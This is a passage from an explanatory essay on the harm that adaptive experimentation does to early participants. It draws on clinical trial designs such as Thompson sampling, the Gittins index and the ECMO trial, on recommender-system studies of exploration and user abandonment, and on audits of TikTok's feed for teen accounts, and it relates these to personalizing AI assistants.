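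That threshold isn't arbitrary, but it is far too high for grave harms. Tarsney says that a judge should surely worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He treats 50% as a minimum and allows stricter rules, but the principle doesn't determine how much stricter they should be.

The developer will probably choose the limit, and it has an interest in setting it high. It could even wait for the results and then pick the limit that makes its own assistant look best. Setting the limit before the test would prevent this, and so would publishing the results for several limits, as in the table above. But the developer would still have to estimate the losses, and for many new users it has no record of what happened after they closed the conversation.

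## How do medical trials limit the harm to their first patients?

Researchers in medical trials keep better records, because they follow their patients and count what happens to them. Trials also have the cold-start problem, since doctors can find out which of two treatments is better only by giving some patients the worse one.

In 1933, William Thompson worried about the patients who would get the worse treatment while doctors waited for firm evidence. He proposed a rule, now called Thompson sampling, under which a patient's chance of getting a treatment equals the current probability that it is the better one. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces the field of response-adaptive randomization back to this proposal. In these trials, patients' chances of getting each treatment change as results arrive.

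Suppose doctors know nothing about treatments A and B, so they consider all success rates equally likely. The first patient on A recovers and the first on B doesn't. The probability that A is better is now 5/6, so the rule gives the next patient an 83% chance of getting A, even though two patients are very little evidence.

### How many patients should a trial include?

Most trials simply split patients evenly between the treatments, and doctors apply the result afterwards. This is the explore-then-commit plan again, with patients in place of requests. In the 1960s, Frank Anscombe and Theodore Colton asked how large such a trial should be to do the most good for everyone with the disease, inside and outside the trial. The total number of these people is called the patient horizon.

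Suppose one treatment cures 50% of patients and the other 30%, and nobody knows which is which. The table shows how many fewer patients are cured in total than if everyone had received the better treatment from the start.

| Patients on each treatment | Chance of choosing wrongly | Cures lost, rare disease (200 patients) | Cures lost, common disease (100,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 8.5 | 3,620 |
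| 20 | 10% | 7.1 | 1,950 |
| 50 | 2% | 10.4 | 404 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 20 | 55 |
| 150 | 0.02% | – | 34 |

For the rare disease, the best trial has about 40 patients, 20 on each treatment, which is a fifth of everyone who has the disease. For the common disease, it has about 300 patients, 150 on each treatment, which is 0.3% of everyone who has it. A trial of 40 people would be a serious mistake for the common disease, because it would leave a 10% chance of giving the worse treatment to almost 100,000 people.

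If all 200 people with the rare disease join the trial, its result will be very reliable, but there will be no patients left to use it. The 200 will lose 20 cures, the same number as if their doctors had chosen each person's treatment by coin toss and learned nothing. The review *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* calls this the "trial benefit paradox".

The table assumes a gap of 20 percentage points, which the doctors wouldn't know. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, allow for this by averaging over all the success rates the treatments might have. They prove that the best trial size then grows with the square root of the number of patients, N. If all success rates are equally likely, a trial with n patients on each treatment loses about

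n/3 + N/(6n)

cures. The n/3 is what the trial's own patients lose. The other term is what later patients lose through wrong choices, and it shrinks as the trial grows. The sum is smallest when n = √(N/2), which gives 10 patients on each treatment for the rare disease and 224 for the common one.

Hardly anyone has designed a real trial this way, partly because the best trial by this standard may require only weak evidence. In one of Stallard and colleagues' examples, a trial of 102 patients would lead to a new treatment being recommended 39% of the time even if its benefits only just covered its costs. Regulators usually want the chance of such a false positive to be 5% or less. But if only the total matters, this false positive does no harm, because patients do equally well either way. The same researchers calculate that a more conventional trial of 704 patients would be the right size for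 a population of a little over 100,000.

### Favouring the treatment that seems better

A trial can do more for its own patients by using results as they come in to choose the next patient's treatment. In the 1970s, John Gittins found the best rule for a bandit problem in which the choices never end and each reward counts slightly less than the one before. The rule gives each treatment a number, called its Gittins index, and the next patient gets the treatment with the highest index. The index is the treatment's estimated success rate plus a bonus that shrinks as more patients receive that treatment.

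Because of this bonus, the rule that does best for patients as a group sometimes gives one of them the treatment with the poorer record. In the tables of *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), a treatment that has worked for 1 of 3 patients gets an index of 0.67, while one that has worked for 5 of 10 gets 0.65, so the next patient receives the first treatment. When only 40 patients remain, a version of the index for trials of fixed length reverses that choice, because few people are left to benefit from the information.

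The same paper reports simulated trials with 148 patients, in which the old treatment works 30% of the time and the new one 50%. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real difference by the usual standard of significance.

| Allocation | Share on the better treatment | Expected successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances throughout | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| A cautious form of Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
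| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 100% | 74.0 | – |

With the Gittins index, regret falls from about 15 lost successes to 4, but the trial usually fails to show that one treatment is better. On average only 19 patients get the worse treatment, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The estimates are also biased. If a treatment happens to do badly in its first patients, the rule stops using it, so no later results can correct its low average.

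*Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (Smith and Villar, 2017) found similar results for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. In simulations of a two-treatment trial with 116 patients, the Gittins index raised the share of patients on the better treatment from 50% to 88% but cut statistical power from 90% to 24%. In about 5% of the simulated trials, the rule dropped the better treatment early because its first results were poor.

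In the trial with 148 patients, the Gittins index gains 11 successes, but its lower power can harm later patients. If doctors adopt the new treatment only after a significant result, the index lowers the chance that they adopt it by 44.5 percentage points. Without the new treatment, each later patient's chance of success is 20 percentage points lower, so the expected loss is 0.445 × 0.2 = 0.089 successes per later patient. The Gittins index therefore does more harm than good once more than about 124 later patients depend on the result.

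This calculation depends on how doctors respond to weak evidence. In those simulations, the Gittins index favoured the worse treatment at the end of only 0.35% of trials. If doctors used whichever treatment was favoured at the end, almost all later patients would get the better one, and the low power would hardly matter. Doctors have good reasons to ask for stronger evidence, since many new treatments don't work and manufacturers have an interest in saying they do. An assistant choosing between two ways of laying out an answer doesn't need evidence that strong.

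Some designs provide most of the benefit to patients and most of the statistical power. In the 2015 paper's simulations with four treatments and 423 patients, one design reserves one place in four for the standard treatment and allocates the rest by Gittins index. It yields 182 successes, compared with 148 when patients have an equal chance of receiving each treatment, and raises the power from 81% to 92.5%.

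*A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* (Williamson, Jacko and colleagues, 2016) applies a similar idea to two treatments. It starts from the allocation that maximizes expected successes, but the power of that allocation stays below 30% in simulated trials of 75 patients. The design therefore gives every patient at least a 10% chance of each treatment and penalizes any allocation that puts fewer than 15% of patients on one of them. Its power is close to that of an even split, and up to 35 percentage points more patients get the better treatment.

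However, the design tends to fill the quota for the worse treatment near the end of the trial, when the evidence against that treatment is strongest. The patients who fill it get that treatment only to make the comparison more reliable. Total loss is low, but these patients would have a stronger complaint than the first ones, whose doctors didn't know which treatment was worse.

### The ECMO trial

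In 1985, Robert Bartlett and colleagues published one of the first trials to use response-adaptive randomization. In newborns with failing lungs, it compared conventional treatment with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

The ECMO trial used a "randomized play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. Each ball stands for a treatment. A success adds a ball for the treatment the patient had, and a failure adds one for the other. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, a survival on ECMO followed by a death on conventional treatment leaves three ECMO balls and one conventional one, so the next baby has a 75% chance of ECMO. Each further survival on ECMO raises that chance.

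Twelve babies took part. Eleven received ECMO and survived. One received conventional treatment and died.

The trial limited harm to the babies in it about as well as it could have, but it produced weak evidence. If one of the twelve was going to die whatever the doctors did, the chance that it would be the one on conventional treatment was 1 in 12, or about 8%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Robertson and colleagues report that critics still cite the trial as a main reason to avoid response-adaptive randomization, and that researchers made little use of the method for the next 20 years.

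Because of the imbalance, other researchers ran a second trial. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, explains that an even split is hard to defend when there is already strong evidence that one treatment may help patients greatly. The second trial split the babies evenly, but only until four had died on one of the treatments. All nine babies on ECMO survived this phase, and four of the ten on conventional treatment died. Later babies in the trial received ECMO.

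If we count only deaths on the worse treatment, the 1985 trial did better, with one death rather than four. But it left enough doubt that doctors ran another trial, so part of the later harm arguably should be attributed to it. A measure of early harm that covers only the trial itself would miss this.

The ECMO trial used one rule with very few patients, and other rules behave differently. A common worry is that bad luck early in a trial will send most patients to the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients with success rates of 25% and 35%. With Thompson sampling, the worse treatment got over 20 more patients than the better one in about 14% of trials, twice as often as when a coin toss assigned each patient. Several other adaptive rules did this in 1% of trials or fewer. When the better treatment's success rate was above about 40%, the coin toss was more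 likely than any adaptive rule to produce such an imbalance. So the risk is greatest when the treatments are nearly equal, which is also when giving a patient the worse one does the least harm.

### May a doctor leave the choice to chance?

A doctor can let chance decide her patient's treatment without giving him care that the profession regards as inferior, provided that medical experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better. Benjamin Freedman called this disagreement clinical equipoise in 1987, and used it to answer the worry that a doctor who believes one treatment is better fails her patient by enrolling him in a trial. She may have a preference herself, as long as well-informed colleagues have the opposite one.

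Equipoise works like a constraint. No patient may get a treatment that no reasonable group of experts would recommend, however many patients the trial would help in total. It is less clear how equipoise applies when the trial itself starts to favour one treatment.

In an August 2026 debate in the journal *Clinical Trials*, Baas, Pin and colleagues objected to treating fixed designs as the automatic choice (*Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*). They define an adaptive design as any trial that changes in response to its own data according to rules set in advance. The trial might change patients' chances of getting each treatment, the number of patients or the list of treatments.

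Baas and colleagues mainly argue that designers have to guess a good deal before a trial starts. If patients' results vary more than expected, a fixed trial may end without an answer, and its patients will have taken risks for nothing. In an adaptive trial, researchers can check the variation partway through and enrol more people. Baas and colleagues admit that adaptive trials are more complicated, that they need experienced statisticians, and that people who see the early results may influence the rest of the trial. They conclude that researchers should have to justify either kind of design on ethical grounds.

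*Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes and answers commentaries by Colin Begg, Stephen Senn and Janet Wittes. Begg calls response-adaptive randomization "explicitly unethical". According to the rejoinder, he assumes that equipoise requires the medical community to be evenly divided. On that assumption, investigators who give patients a 70% chance of one treatment already accept that it is probably better, and should not give anyone the other one.

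Baas and colleagues reply that experts are almost never evenly divided, even when a trial begins. Suppose 40% of them favour a treatment. Those doctors may ethically give it to all their patients, so it can't be unethical for a trial to give a patient some chance of getting it. This seems right, and it defeats the claim that shifting away from equal chances is always wrong, but it doesn't justify every shift. If the results become so strong that no reasonable minority of experts still favours the losing treatment, even a 10% chance of getting it is too high. The adaptive rule gives that treatment to fewer people, but those who get it have no better reason to accept it.

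Unequal chances also encourage free riding. A patient who could safely wait would benefit from letting others go first, though a newborn who can't breathe doesn't have that option.

Senn's commentary distinguishes designs that change the ratio of patients between treatments from those that don't. Changing the ratio can make one of two equally good treatments look better. Suppose 40% of the first hundred patients in a trial recover on either treatment, and 60% of the second hundred do because they are healthier. The trial splits the first hundred evenly, then gives the new treatment to 80 of the second hundred. Altogether, 68 of 130 patients recover on the new treatment (52%) and 32 of 70 on the old one (46%), only because a larger share of the new treatment's patients came from the healthier second hundred.

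Comparing patients only with others who joined at about the same time removes this error. The rejoinder therefore argues that a constant ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid result, provided the analysis suits the design. That is correct in principle, but it makes the statisticians' work harder. Baas and colleagues concede in their original paper that some trends over time would be hard to handle with a plan made in advance.

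Wittes worries that the committees that monitor trials would have to understand complicated designs while also watching over patients' safety. Begg thinks that no protocol can foresee everything and that these committees need to use their judgement. Baas and colleagues agree about unforeseen events. But for uncertainties the designers already know about, they want a rule set in advance, because a committee that improvises can make the results impossible to interpret.

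Begg also says that trials with planned early looks at the data are so common that "fixed" designs hardly exist. But the rejoinder cites a 2016 review that found only 74 trials with planned early looks among 54,752 registered ones. Another review found that about a third of trials published in leading journals before 2005 used a monitoring committee or looked at the data early. These figures are old, but they suggest that many trials had no formal way of stopping when patients began to do badly.

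### When to stop

The death limit in the second ECMO trial is a worst-case rule. However bad one treatment was, at most four babies could die on it before the even split ended. Minimizing expected regret doesn't guarantee such a limit. The limit also doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how good the treatments are, which is useful when people disagree as strongly as they did about ECMO.

Most stopping rules end a trial when the evidence reaches a set strength, rather than when deaths reach a set number. As the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains, the evidence may settle the question long before a trial is due to end, and patients may then keep receiving a treatment that doctors could have known was inferior. A monitoring committee can prevent this by examining the results at set times.

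Each look at the data is another chance to be fooled by luck. If the treatments are equally good, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but five evenly spaced tests do so about 14% of the time. One common remedy, the Haybittle–Peto rule, is to stop early only if the p-value is below 0.001, and to keep a threshold of about 0.05 for the final analysis. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good.)

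If a committee looked at the trial with 148 patients halfway through, 37 would have received each treatment. If 11 had recovered on the old treatment, the committee would stop the trial only if at least 26 had recovered on the new one. With true success rates of 30% and 50%, a difference that large would appear only about 4% of the time, so the trial would almost always continue, and about half the remaining patients would get the worse treatment. The rule prevents the most extreme losses but allows moderate ones in exchange for a more reliable answer.

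Baas and colleagues value such rules partly because they make researchers say beforehand how much evidence is enough. Without one, a committee has to weigh the patients' interests against the trial's while looking at the results. Stopping early also makes the estimate of the treatment's effect less precise and often exaggerated, because trials tend to stop when chance has made the winning treatment look better than it is.

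### A cap on the chance of an overdose

In early trials of cancer drugs, researchers often look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, which they might define as the dose at which a third of patients would have a severe side effect. They don't know this dose at the start. Raising the dose quickly may poison people, but raising it slowly leaves many patients with too little of the drug to help them.

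Escalation with overdose control limits the risk of giving a patient too high a dose. After each result, a statistical model updates the probability that each dose is above the maximum tolerated dose. The next patient gets the highest dose for which this probability is no more than a set figure, typically 25%. If the probability is 12% for 150 mg, 22% for 200 mg and 38% for 250 mg, the patient gets 200 mg.

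This constraint on risk avoids a problem with limits on expected harm, which can be met even when there is a small chance of disaster. But it caps only the chance that the dose is too high, not how much too high it is. It also doesn't limit severe reactions to 25% of patients, since a third of patients would have one at exactly the maximum dose.

If doses can vary continuously, capping the chance of an overdose at 25% picks the dose that minimizes expected loss when each milligram too much counts three times as much as each milligram too little. At that dose, one more milligram has a 25% chance of adding 3 units of loss and a 75% chance of saving 1 unit, so the two cancel. A 10% cap would correspond to a ratio of nine to one. A researcher who finds 25% arbitrary can instead ask doctors and patients how much worse an overdose is than an underdose, which they may find easier to answer than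 what the cap should be.

Some versions start at 25% and let the cap rise towards 50% as the trial goes on. This gives the first patients the most protection against overdoses, when the model has the least data. The usual bandit algorithms experiment most at that stage. But the lower cap also makes early patients the most likely to get a dose too weak to help.

### What carries over to an assistant

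Researchers usually run a trial to find one answer that will help thousands of later patients, whereas each user of a personalizing assistant is more like the only patient with a very rare disease. The closest medical equivalent is an N-of-1 trial, in which a single patient tries several treatments in turn.

An assistant could copy the consent process from medical trials fairly easily. Before a trial, researchers have to tell patients what the risks are, that their treatment may be chosen at random, and that they can leave without losing their ordinary care. An assistant could tell the user that it wants to try different kinds of answer for a few weeks, and let her refuse. Users who refuse would still need a decent ordinary service, or the choice would mean little. Consent is harder to get for risks that depend on something the user doesn't know about herself, such as undiagnosed kidney disease.

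An ethics committee reviews a medical trial's plan before anyone takes part, and in many trials a separate monitoring committee can recommend stopping. Developers could arrange the same oversight for an experiment on a million users. A committee couldn't review every choice an assistant makes in conversation, but it could review the rule the assistant uses to choose, much as ethics committees now review adaptive trial designs.

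This works only if the rule stays fixed. Baas and colleagues accept changes during a trial because the protocol specifies in advance what will change and in response to which data. A learning algorithm can meet that condition, but not if its developer replaces the underlying model halfway through or decides afterwards which outcomes to count. Trials also compare a few treatments on an outcome chosen beforehand, whereas people ask assistants about almost anything. A protocol is therefore much easier to write for one well-defined choice, such as how to answer questions about diet and blood pressure, than for everything an assistant does.

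Follow-up is the largest obstacle to using these methods for an assistant. The adaptive designs of Williamson and colleagues assume that each patient's result arrives before the next patient needs treatment. Some delay does little damage. When Smith and Villar updated Thompson sampling only after every 20 patients, the share on the better treatment fell from 73% to 70%. But an assistant often gets no result at all, which would leave a monitoring committee with nothing to review. Asking users whether they liked an answer doesn't replace the missing results, because the woman who took the salt substitute might have been happy with her dinner while her potassium was rising.

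Trials also have a problem that developers would inherit. Many participants believe that the researchers have chosen the best treatment for them, even after reading that a random draw will decide. People who hold this belief, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception, haven't really agreed to the risk they are taking. Response-adaptive randomization makes the belief slightly less wrong, since it shifts the odds towards the better treatment, but it may also make the belief harder to correct.

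The same mistake is more understandable in an assistant's users. A trial participant has at least signed a form and met a researcher. Someone who asks an assistant about her blood pressure has come for advice, and an answer the system chose partly to learn from her looks just like one it chose for her benefit.

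## What do early mistakes do to new users of recommender systems?

A service that recommends songs, videos or products can usually record whether a new user plays a recommended song, for example, and whether she comes back the next day. Developers of these recommender systems can therefore test the effects of early mistakes on far more people than a medical trial could enrol. But their records mostly show clicks and departures, which are better evidence of the platform's losses than of harm to the user.

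### Users onboard only once

Someone who joins YouTube Music first sees a screen of artists and picks the ones she likes. She can scroll for more and stop whenever she wants. If she has never heard of most of the artists, she may give up before the service has learned anything about her, and her first recommendations will probably be poor.

Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* that testing new versions of the onboarding screen on real people is unusually risky. A recommender can follow a bad song recommendation with a better one, but users onboard only once, so a bad test version leaves "no opportunity for recovery".

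The researchers therefore used the records of earlier newcomers to train simulated users on which artists people pick and when they stop. They tested a new version of the screen on both simulated and real users, then compared both results with what happened after the launch.

| Test | Users | Change in artists picked (95% interval) | Change in artists shown (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | About 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
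| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the final result than the live experiment did. In another comparison, three short live tests each ranked three versions of the screen differently. The simulation produced the same ranking as the full test, but only one of the short tests did. A developer could use the simulation to discard weak versions before any newcomer sees them, as long as the new versions are not too different from the old ones.

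However, the researchers inferred each person's real taste from what they listened to in the weeks after onboarding. Newcomers who disliked the first screen and never returned left no such data, so the simulated users resemble the people who stayed. The stakes are also low, since a poor artist screen is unlikely to do worse than bore someone.

### The cost of exploring and the value of the data

After a user joins, the service can keep exploring by showing her things she may not like. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) separately measured the harm from this exploration and the benefit of the resulting data, in a four-week experiment on Facebook Watch, Meta's video service. For some users, about 6% of the videos were exploratory, meaning they came from creators new to that user. The researchers also trained two versions of the ranking model on equal amounts of data, one with the data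 from exploration and one without.

| Exploratory videos shown? | Model trained on exploration data? | Engagement, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |

If the whole 0.53% drop came from the exploratory videos, each earned about 9% less engagement than the video it replaced. The users who gained saw no exploratory videos but had a model trained on other people's reactions to them. They are the free riders that Jung and colleagues described in theory. Users who saw exploratory videos and also had the better model neither gained nor lost much engagement, but they formed 3.5% more lasting connections with creators.

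This exploration did little harm, partly because the system chose creators similar to those the user already watched. It can't do that for somebody with no history, so exploration probably harms new users more. The experiment covered users in general and didn't measure how much more.

*Trinity* (2026) reports a more recent test of a system designed for new users and new parts of a service. On Microsoft's MSN products, the new system raised the time people spent by 5.61% compared with the existing one. This suggests that the existing system had been serving people noticeably worse than it could have. But the test lasted only five days in August 2025. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects the experience of several platforms, effect sizes commonly shift after the first few days, and one platform discards the data from those days. Effects on whether users stay are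 especially likely to change after an experiment of normal length ends.

### Do people leave after a poor recommendation?

In *Sequential Learning of Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, Bastani, Harsha and colleagues looked for this effect in a large airline's records. Over a year, the airline sent members of its loyalty programme seven e-mail campaigns recommending destinations. Everyone got the same recommendations, so they suited some people and not others. The researchers used the clicks of 130,510 customers in the first five campaigns to estimate how relevant the sixth and seventh were to each person. They then tested whether the relevance of the sixth e-mail helped to predict clicks on the seventh.

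The relevance of the sixth e-mail affected clicks on the seventh more than the seventh's own relevance did. One extra point of relevance in the sixth e-mail raised the odds of a click on the seventh by about 6%, compared with 2% for an extra point in the seventh. The researchers conclude that customers who get an irrelevant recommendation tend to ignore the next one.

That is plausible, but the data allow another explanation. A customer who clicks on most airline e-mails may get high relevance scores for all of them, and would also be likely to click on the seventh. Controlling for the seventh e-mail's score only partly solves this problem. Randomly sending some people a poor recommendation would distinguish between the two explanations, but it would also annoy them.

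If people do leave, the usual formula for cumulative regret doesn't account for it. The formula adds up losses over T requests and takes T as given, but here T depends on how well the early requests went.

### When it is best not to experiment at all

Johari and Schmit's *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) studies a platform that permanently loses a user once it exceeds her tolerance. In one example, a news site profits from sending more e-mails but doesn't know how many each reader will accept before unsubscribing.

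Suppose each e-mail is worth 1 to the site, and readers' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 10 e-mails a week. The site can find a reader's limit only by exceeding it, at which point she leaves for good. Johari and Schmit prove that the best plan is to choose one number of e-mails and never change it, rather than start low and increase it gradually. If the site sends x e-mails a week, a fraction 1 − x/10 of readers stay, so it earns x(1 − x/10) per reader. This is highest at x = 5, where it earns 2.5.

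A gentle start doesn't help. Suppose the site sends three e-mails in the first week and five a week from then on, instead of five from the start. That week it earns 3 from each of the 20% of readers whose limit is between three and five, who would otherwise have left at once, but it earns 2 less from each of the 50% who would have accepted five. The net change is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 on average per reader, and the two plans are the same after the first week.

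The best plan therefore makes half of all new readers unsubscribe straight away. It involves no experiments on individual readers, and it has no regret compared with any other plan that doesn't know their limits in advance. Yet a reader who would have liked two e-mails a week is sent five and unsubscribes, because the site earns more by losing her than by sending her two.

Johari and Schmit find that if users sometimes forgive a bad experience, the platform should instead experiment on each user until it is confident enough about her limit, and then settle on one level.

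### Why ordinary learning algorithms lose everybody

Bastani and colleagues consider a platform with many products rather than a single adjustable setting. Each customer has a favourite product and tolerates anything close enough to it. If a recommendation is too far from that favourite, she leaves for good with probability p.

Suppose there are two products. Of the new customers, 30% can't stand the first, another 30% can't stand the second, and the rest accept either. With p = 50%, 15% of customers leave after the first recommendation, whichever product the platform shows. If a customer would otherwise have made T visits, each worth 1 to her, the expected loss is at least

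0.3 × 0.5 × T = 0.15T

The loss is 15 over 100 visits and 150 over 1,000. No algorithm can avoid it, because it happens before the platform has learned anything. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of visits, T, whereas it could grow as slowly as log T if users never left.

This is unavoidable for only some customers, but standard bandit algorithms can cause it for all of them. To be sure of finding the best product, such an algorithm must occasionally retry products that look poor, in case the first results were misleading. If the customer is picky, she can't stand some of these products, and each of those gives her another chance to leave. With p = 50%, only about one picky customer in 1,000 remains after ten of them. Since the algorithm never stops retrying products, every picky customer leaves eventually. The retries become rarer with time, so when T is large, she usually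 leaves early and loses most of her T visits.

A greedy algorithm, which always recommends what currently looks best, has a similar problem. A customer who is busy one day may respond badly to a product she likes. The algorithm then switches to another product, which she may hate. If she instead responds well to a merely acceptable product, the algorithm may settle on it and never find her favourite.

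A quantity "in proportion to" another can still be small, though. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two kinds of reader and two categories of article, which we can call sports and economics. A reader leaves the first time she doesn't click.

| Reader | Share of readers | Chance of clicking on sports | Chance of clicking on economics |
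|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fan | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Other | 60% | 28% | 39% |

The best plan is to recommend economics at first and switch to sports at the seventh article. Sports fans are slightly more likely than other readers to click on economics too, so by then they make up 44% of the readers still there, and they will stay much longer if they get sports. A site that always recommends economics has a regret proportional to the number of readers, but it loses only about 12 clicks per million readers because few of them reach the seventh article. Ben-Porat and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret grows only like the square root of the number of readers, but on a site with a million readers it could save at most about 12 clicks.

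### Exploring less, and for whom

Bastani and colleagues propose limiting exploration in advance. The platform uses what it knows about existing customers to choose a set of fairly similar products that most people would tolerate. It then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm within that set. With a smaller set, fewer people leave during learning, but the set is less likely to contain a given customer's favourite.

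They tested this on simulated users based on real film ratings, with up to 100 recommendations each. When a poor recommendation drove users away only 1% of the time, the limit made little difference. At 10%, users stayed on average 1.26 times as long as with the standard methods, and 1.8 times as long at 100%.

The method does not try to keep customers with unusual tastes. The researchers argue that these "tail customers" are rare and that catering to them would drive away the majority. No algorithm can keep everyone, but that doesn't mean the customers lost should always be the ones with unusual tastes. That choice comes from the aim of keeping as many customers as possible, which reflects a view about which losses count.

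This seems acceptable for films, because somebody who likes obscure documentaries can find them elsewhere. In the diet example, the tail customer is the woman with kidney disease, and a set of answers that suits most people with high blood pressure could well include the potassium salt. She might not even leave, since she has no immediate reason to think the advice was bad.

Another approach is to change when the system explores. Yang, Liu and Ying (2022), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, assume that users leave temporarily and that their patience depends on the previous item as well as the current one. Suppose a user leaves only after two disappointments in a row, and the best kind of item pleases her 80% of the time. Showing her something inferior then raises the risk that she leaves five times as much after a disappointment as after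 a success. Their algorithm therefore experiments when she liked the last item and chooses a safer one when she didn't. An assistant could use the same rule knowing only whether the user liked its last answer.

### Is leaving a loss for the user?

The regret formula of Bastani and colleagues assigns zero reward to every visit after a customer leaves. This correctly measures the platform's loss, but the customer may go to a rival, in which case she loses less, or even gains if the rival is better. Suppose the platform would eventually have given her a reward of 1 per visit and the rival gives her 0.8. If she leaves at the start of 100 visits, the formula gives a loss of 100, but she loses only 20.

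Users may also leave to protect themselves from a service that is bad for them. A platform that gets better at keeping people may prevent them from doing so, and this would appear in its records as an improvement. *Evaluating for the long term* notes that engagement and quality can conflict. It cites earlier findings that signals of good content tend to accompany lower predicted engagement, although they can lead people to stay longer in the end.

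### Early influence on what people like

Recommendations may also change a user's tastes, which the models so far assume are fixed and have to be discovered. In *Influencing Bandits*, Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024) analyse a system that tries to move a population towards a chosen option. They model the population's preferences as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each option. Each recommendation adds a ball, in the recommended option's colour if the person likes it and in the other colour if she dislikes it.

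If the urn starts with five balls of each colour, one liked recommendation raises that option's share from 50% to 54.5%. With 500 of each, the same recommendation would raise it only to 50.05%. Early recommendations therefore shift preferences the most, so a system built to steer people has to do so while it still has little data on how they will react.

In this model, the effect of an early push fades slowly if the system stops steering. If each user then gets the option they prefer and likes it 80% of the time, about 16% of the initial difference remains after 1,000 recommendations. The best way to promote an option is sometimes to recommend its rival, because users who dislike the rival move towards the option.

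This is a model of a population, and Nadkarni and colleagues assume that influence declines rather than measuring it. If something similar happens to individuals, it is a problem for all three measures of harm, because each compares what a user got with what would have been best for her. A newcomer whom the system has taught to like sensational videos will later seem well served if she is judged by her new tastes, even though her losses may have grown every week by the tastes she arrived with.

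### The people missing from the average

Departures also distort the measurements. Suppose 1,000 people join a service. Of these, 900 make 100 requests each and lose 1 point on every request. The other 100 lose 30 points on each of their first two requests and then leave. As before, the limit is 10 points per request.

| Measure | All requests | All users who joined | Users still there at the end |
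|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per request | 1.06 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Share with a violation | 0.2% | 10% | 0% |
| Average loss among the worst 1% | 7.4 | 30 | 1 |

The middle column gives every person equal weight, however many requests she made. A developer who looks only at current users finds no violations, although the service failed one newcomer in ten. Counting all requests is hardly better, because the people the service failed made so few. Total loss is even more misleading, because users who left lost 60 points each and users who stayed lost 100. Those who left therefore seem to have had better service, unless the developer also counts what they missed after leaving.

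*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows how this can spoil an A/B test, in which a platform gives two versions to different users and compares the results. In the paper's model, new users keep arriving. The system serves half of them well, with a quality of 75%, and half badly, with a quality of 25%, where quality could be the share of recommendations a user clicks on. The average quality for new users is therefore 50%. But badly served users leave sooner, so at any time three quarters of current users are well served, and the average quality across all current users is 62.5%.

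Now the platform tests a version that raises the lower figure to 44% and reduces the higher one to 70%.

| | Old version | New version in the test | New version in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, current users | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Share of users leaving per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Average quality, newcomers | 50% | 57% | 57% |

The test suggests that the new version is better on both counts, but in the long run average quality falls below its old level and the service has 3.5% fewer users. Ma concludes that short tests on existing users can lead a platform to adopt a change that hurts it.

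That is right for the platform, but the bottom row shows that newcomers are better off on average. The long-run average falls partly because people whom the service used to drive away now stay and are included in it. If the platform rejected the new version because of that fall, it would keep a higher average but leave the people it serves worst without the improvement.

Some experiments count departures directly. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a late-2025 test of recommendations meant to keep people on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit. It counted users as lost if they had been active in the period before the test and never returned during its four weeks. This misses people who came back once during the test and then left for good, and people who had tried the platform earlier and already given up. To measure harm to newcomers, a developer would have to list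 everyone on arrival and keep them all in the figures, as a careful medical trial does with patients who drop out.

### Opening a fresh account

Researchers outside a platform can't see its records, so they audit it by opening new accounts, behaving like a certain type of user and noting how soon something harmful appears. Most of the best-known audits are of TikTok, whose "For You" feed is based largely on how long a person watches each video.

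In 2022, researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* posed as 13-year-olds on TikTok, with two accounts each in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. TikTok recommended content about suicide within 2.6 minutes and eating disorders within eight. One account in each country had a username meant to suggest a vulnerable teenager. According to Good Morning America's *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims*, these accounts got three times as many harmful videos as the others and 12 times as many about self-harm. TikTok disputed the report.

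The human rights organization Amnesty International published results in 2023 from manual tests in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. After 3 to 20 minutes, more than half the feed was about mental health struggles.

For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher ran three TikTok accounts in France in July and August 2025, each registered to a 13-year-old. The researcher watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. This repeated an earlier Amnesty exercise, after the European Union's Digital Services Act had obliged TikTok to reduce such risks to children.

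| Time on the feed | What the accounts saw |
|---|---|
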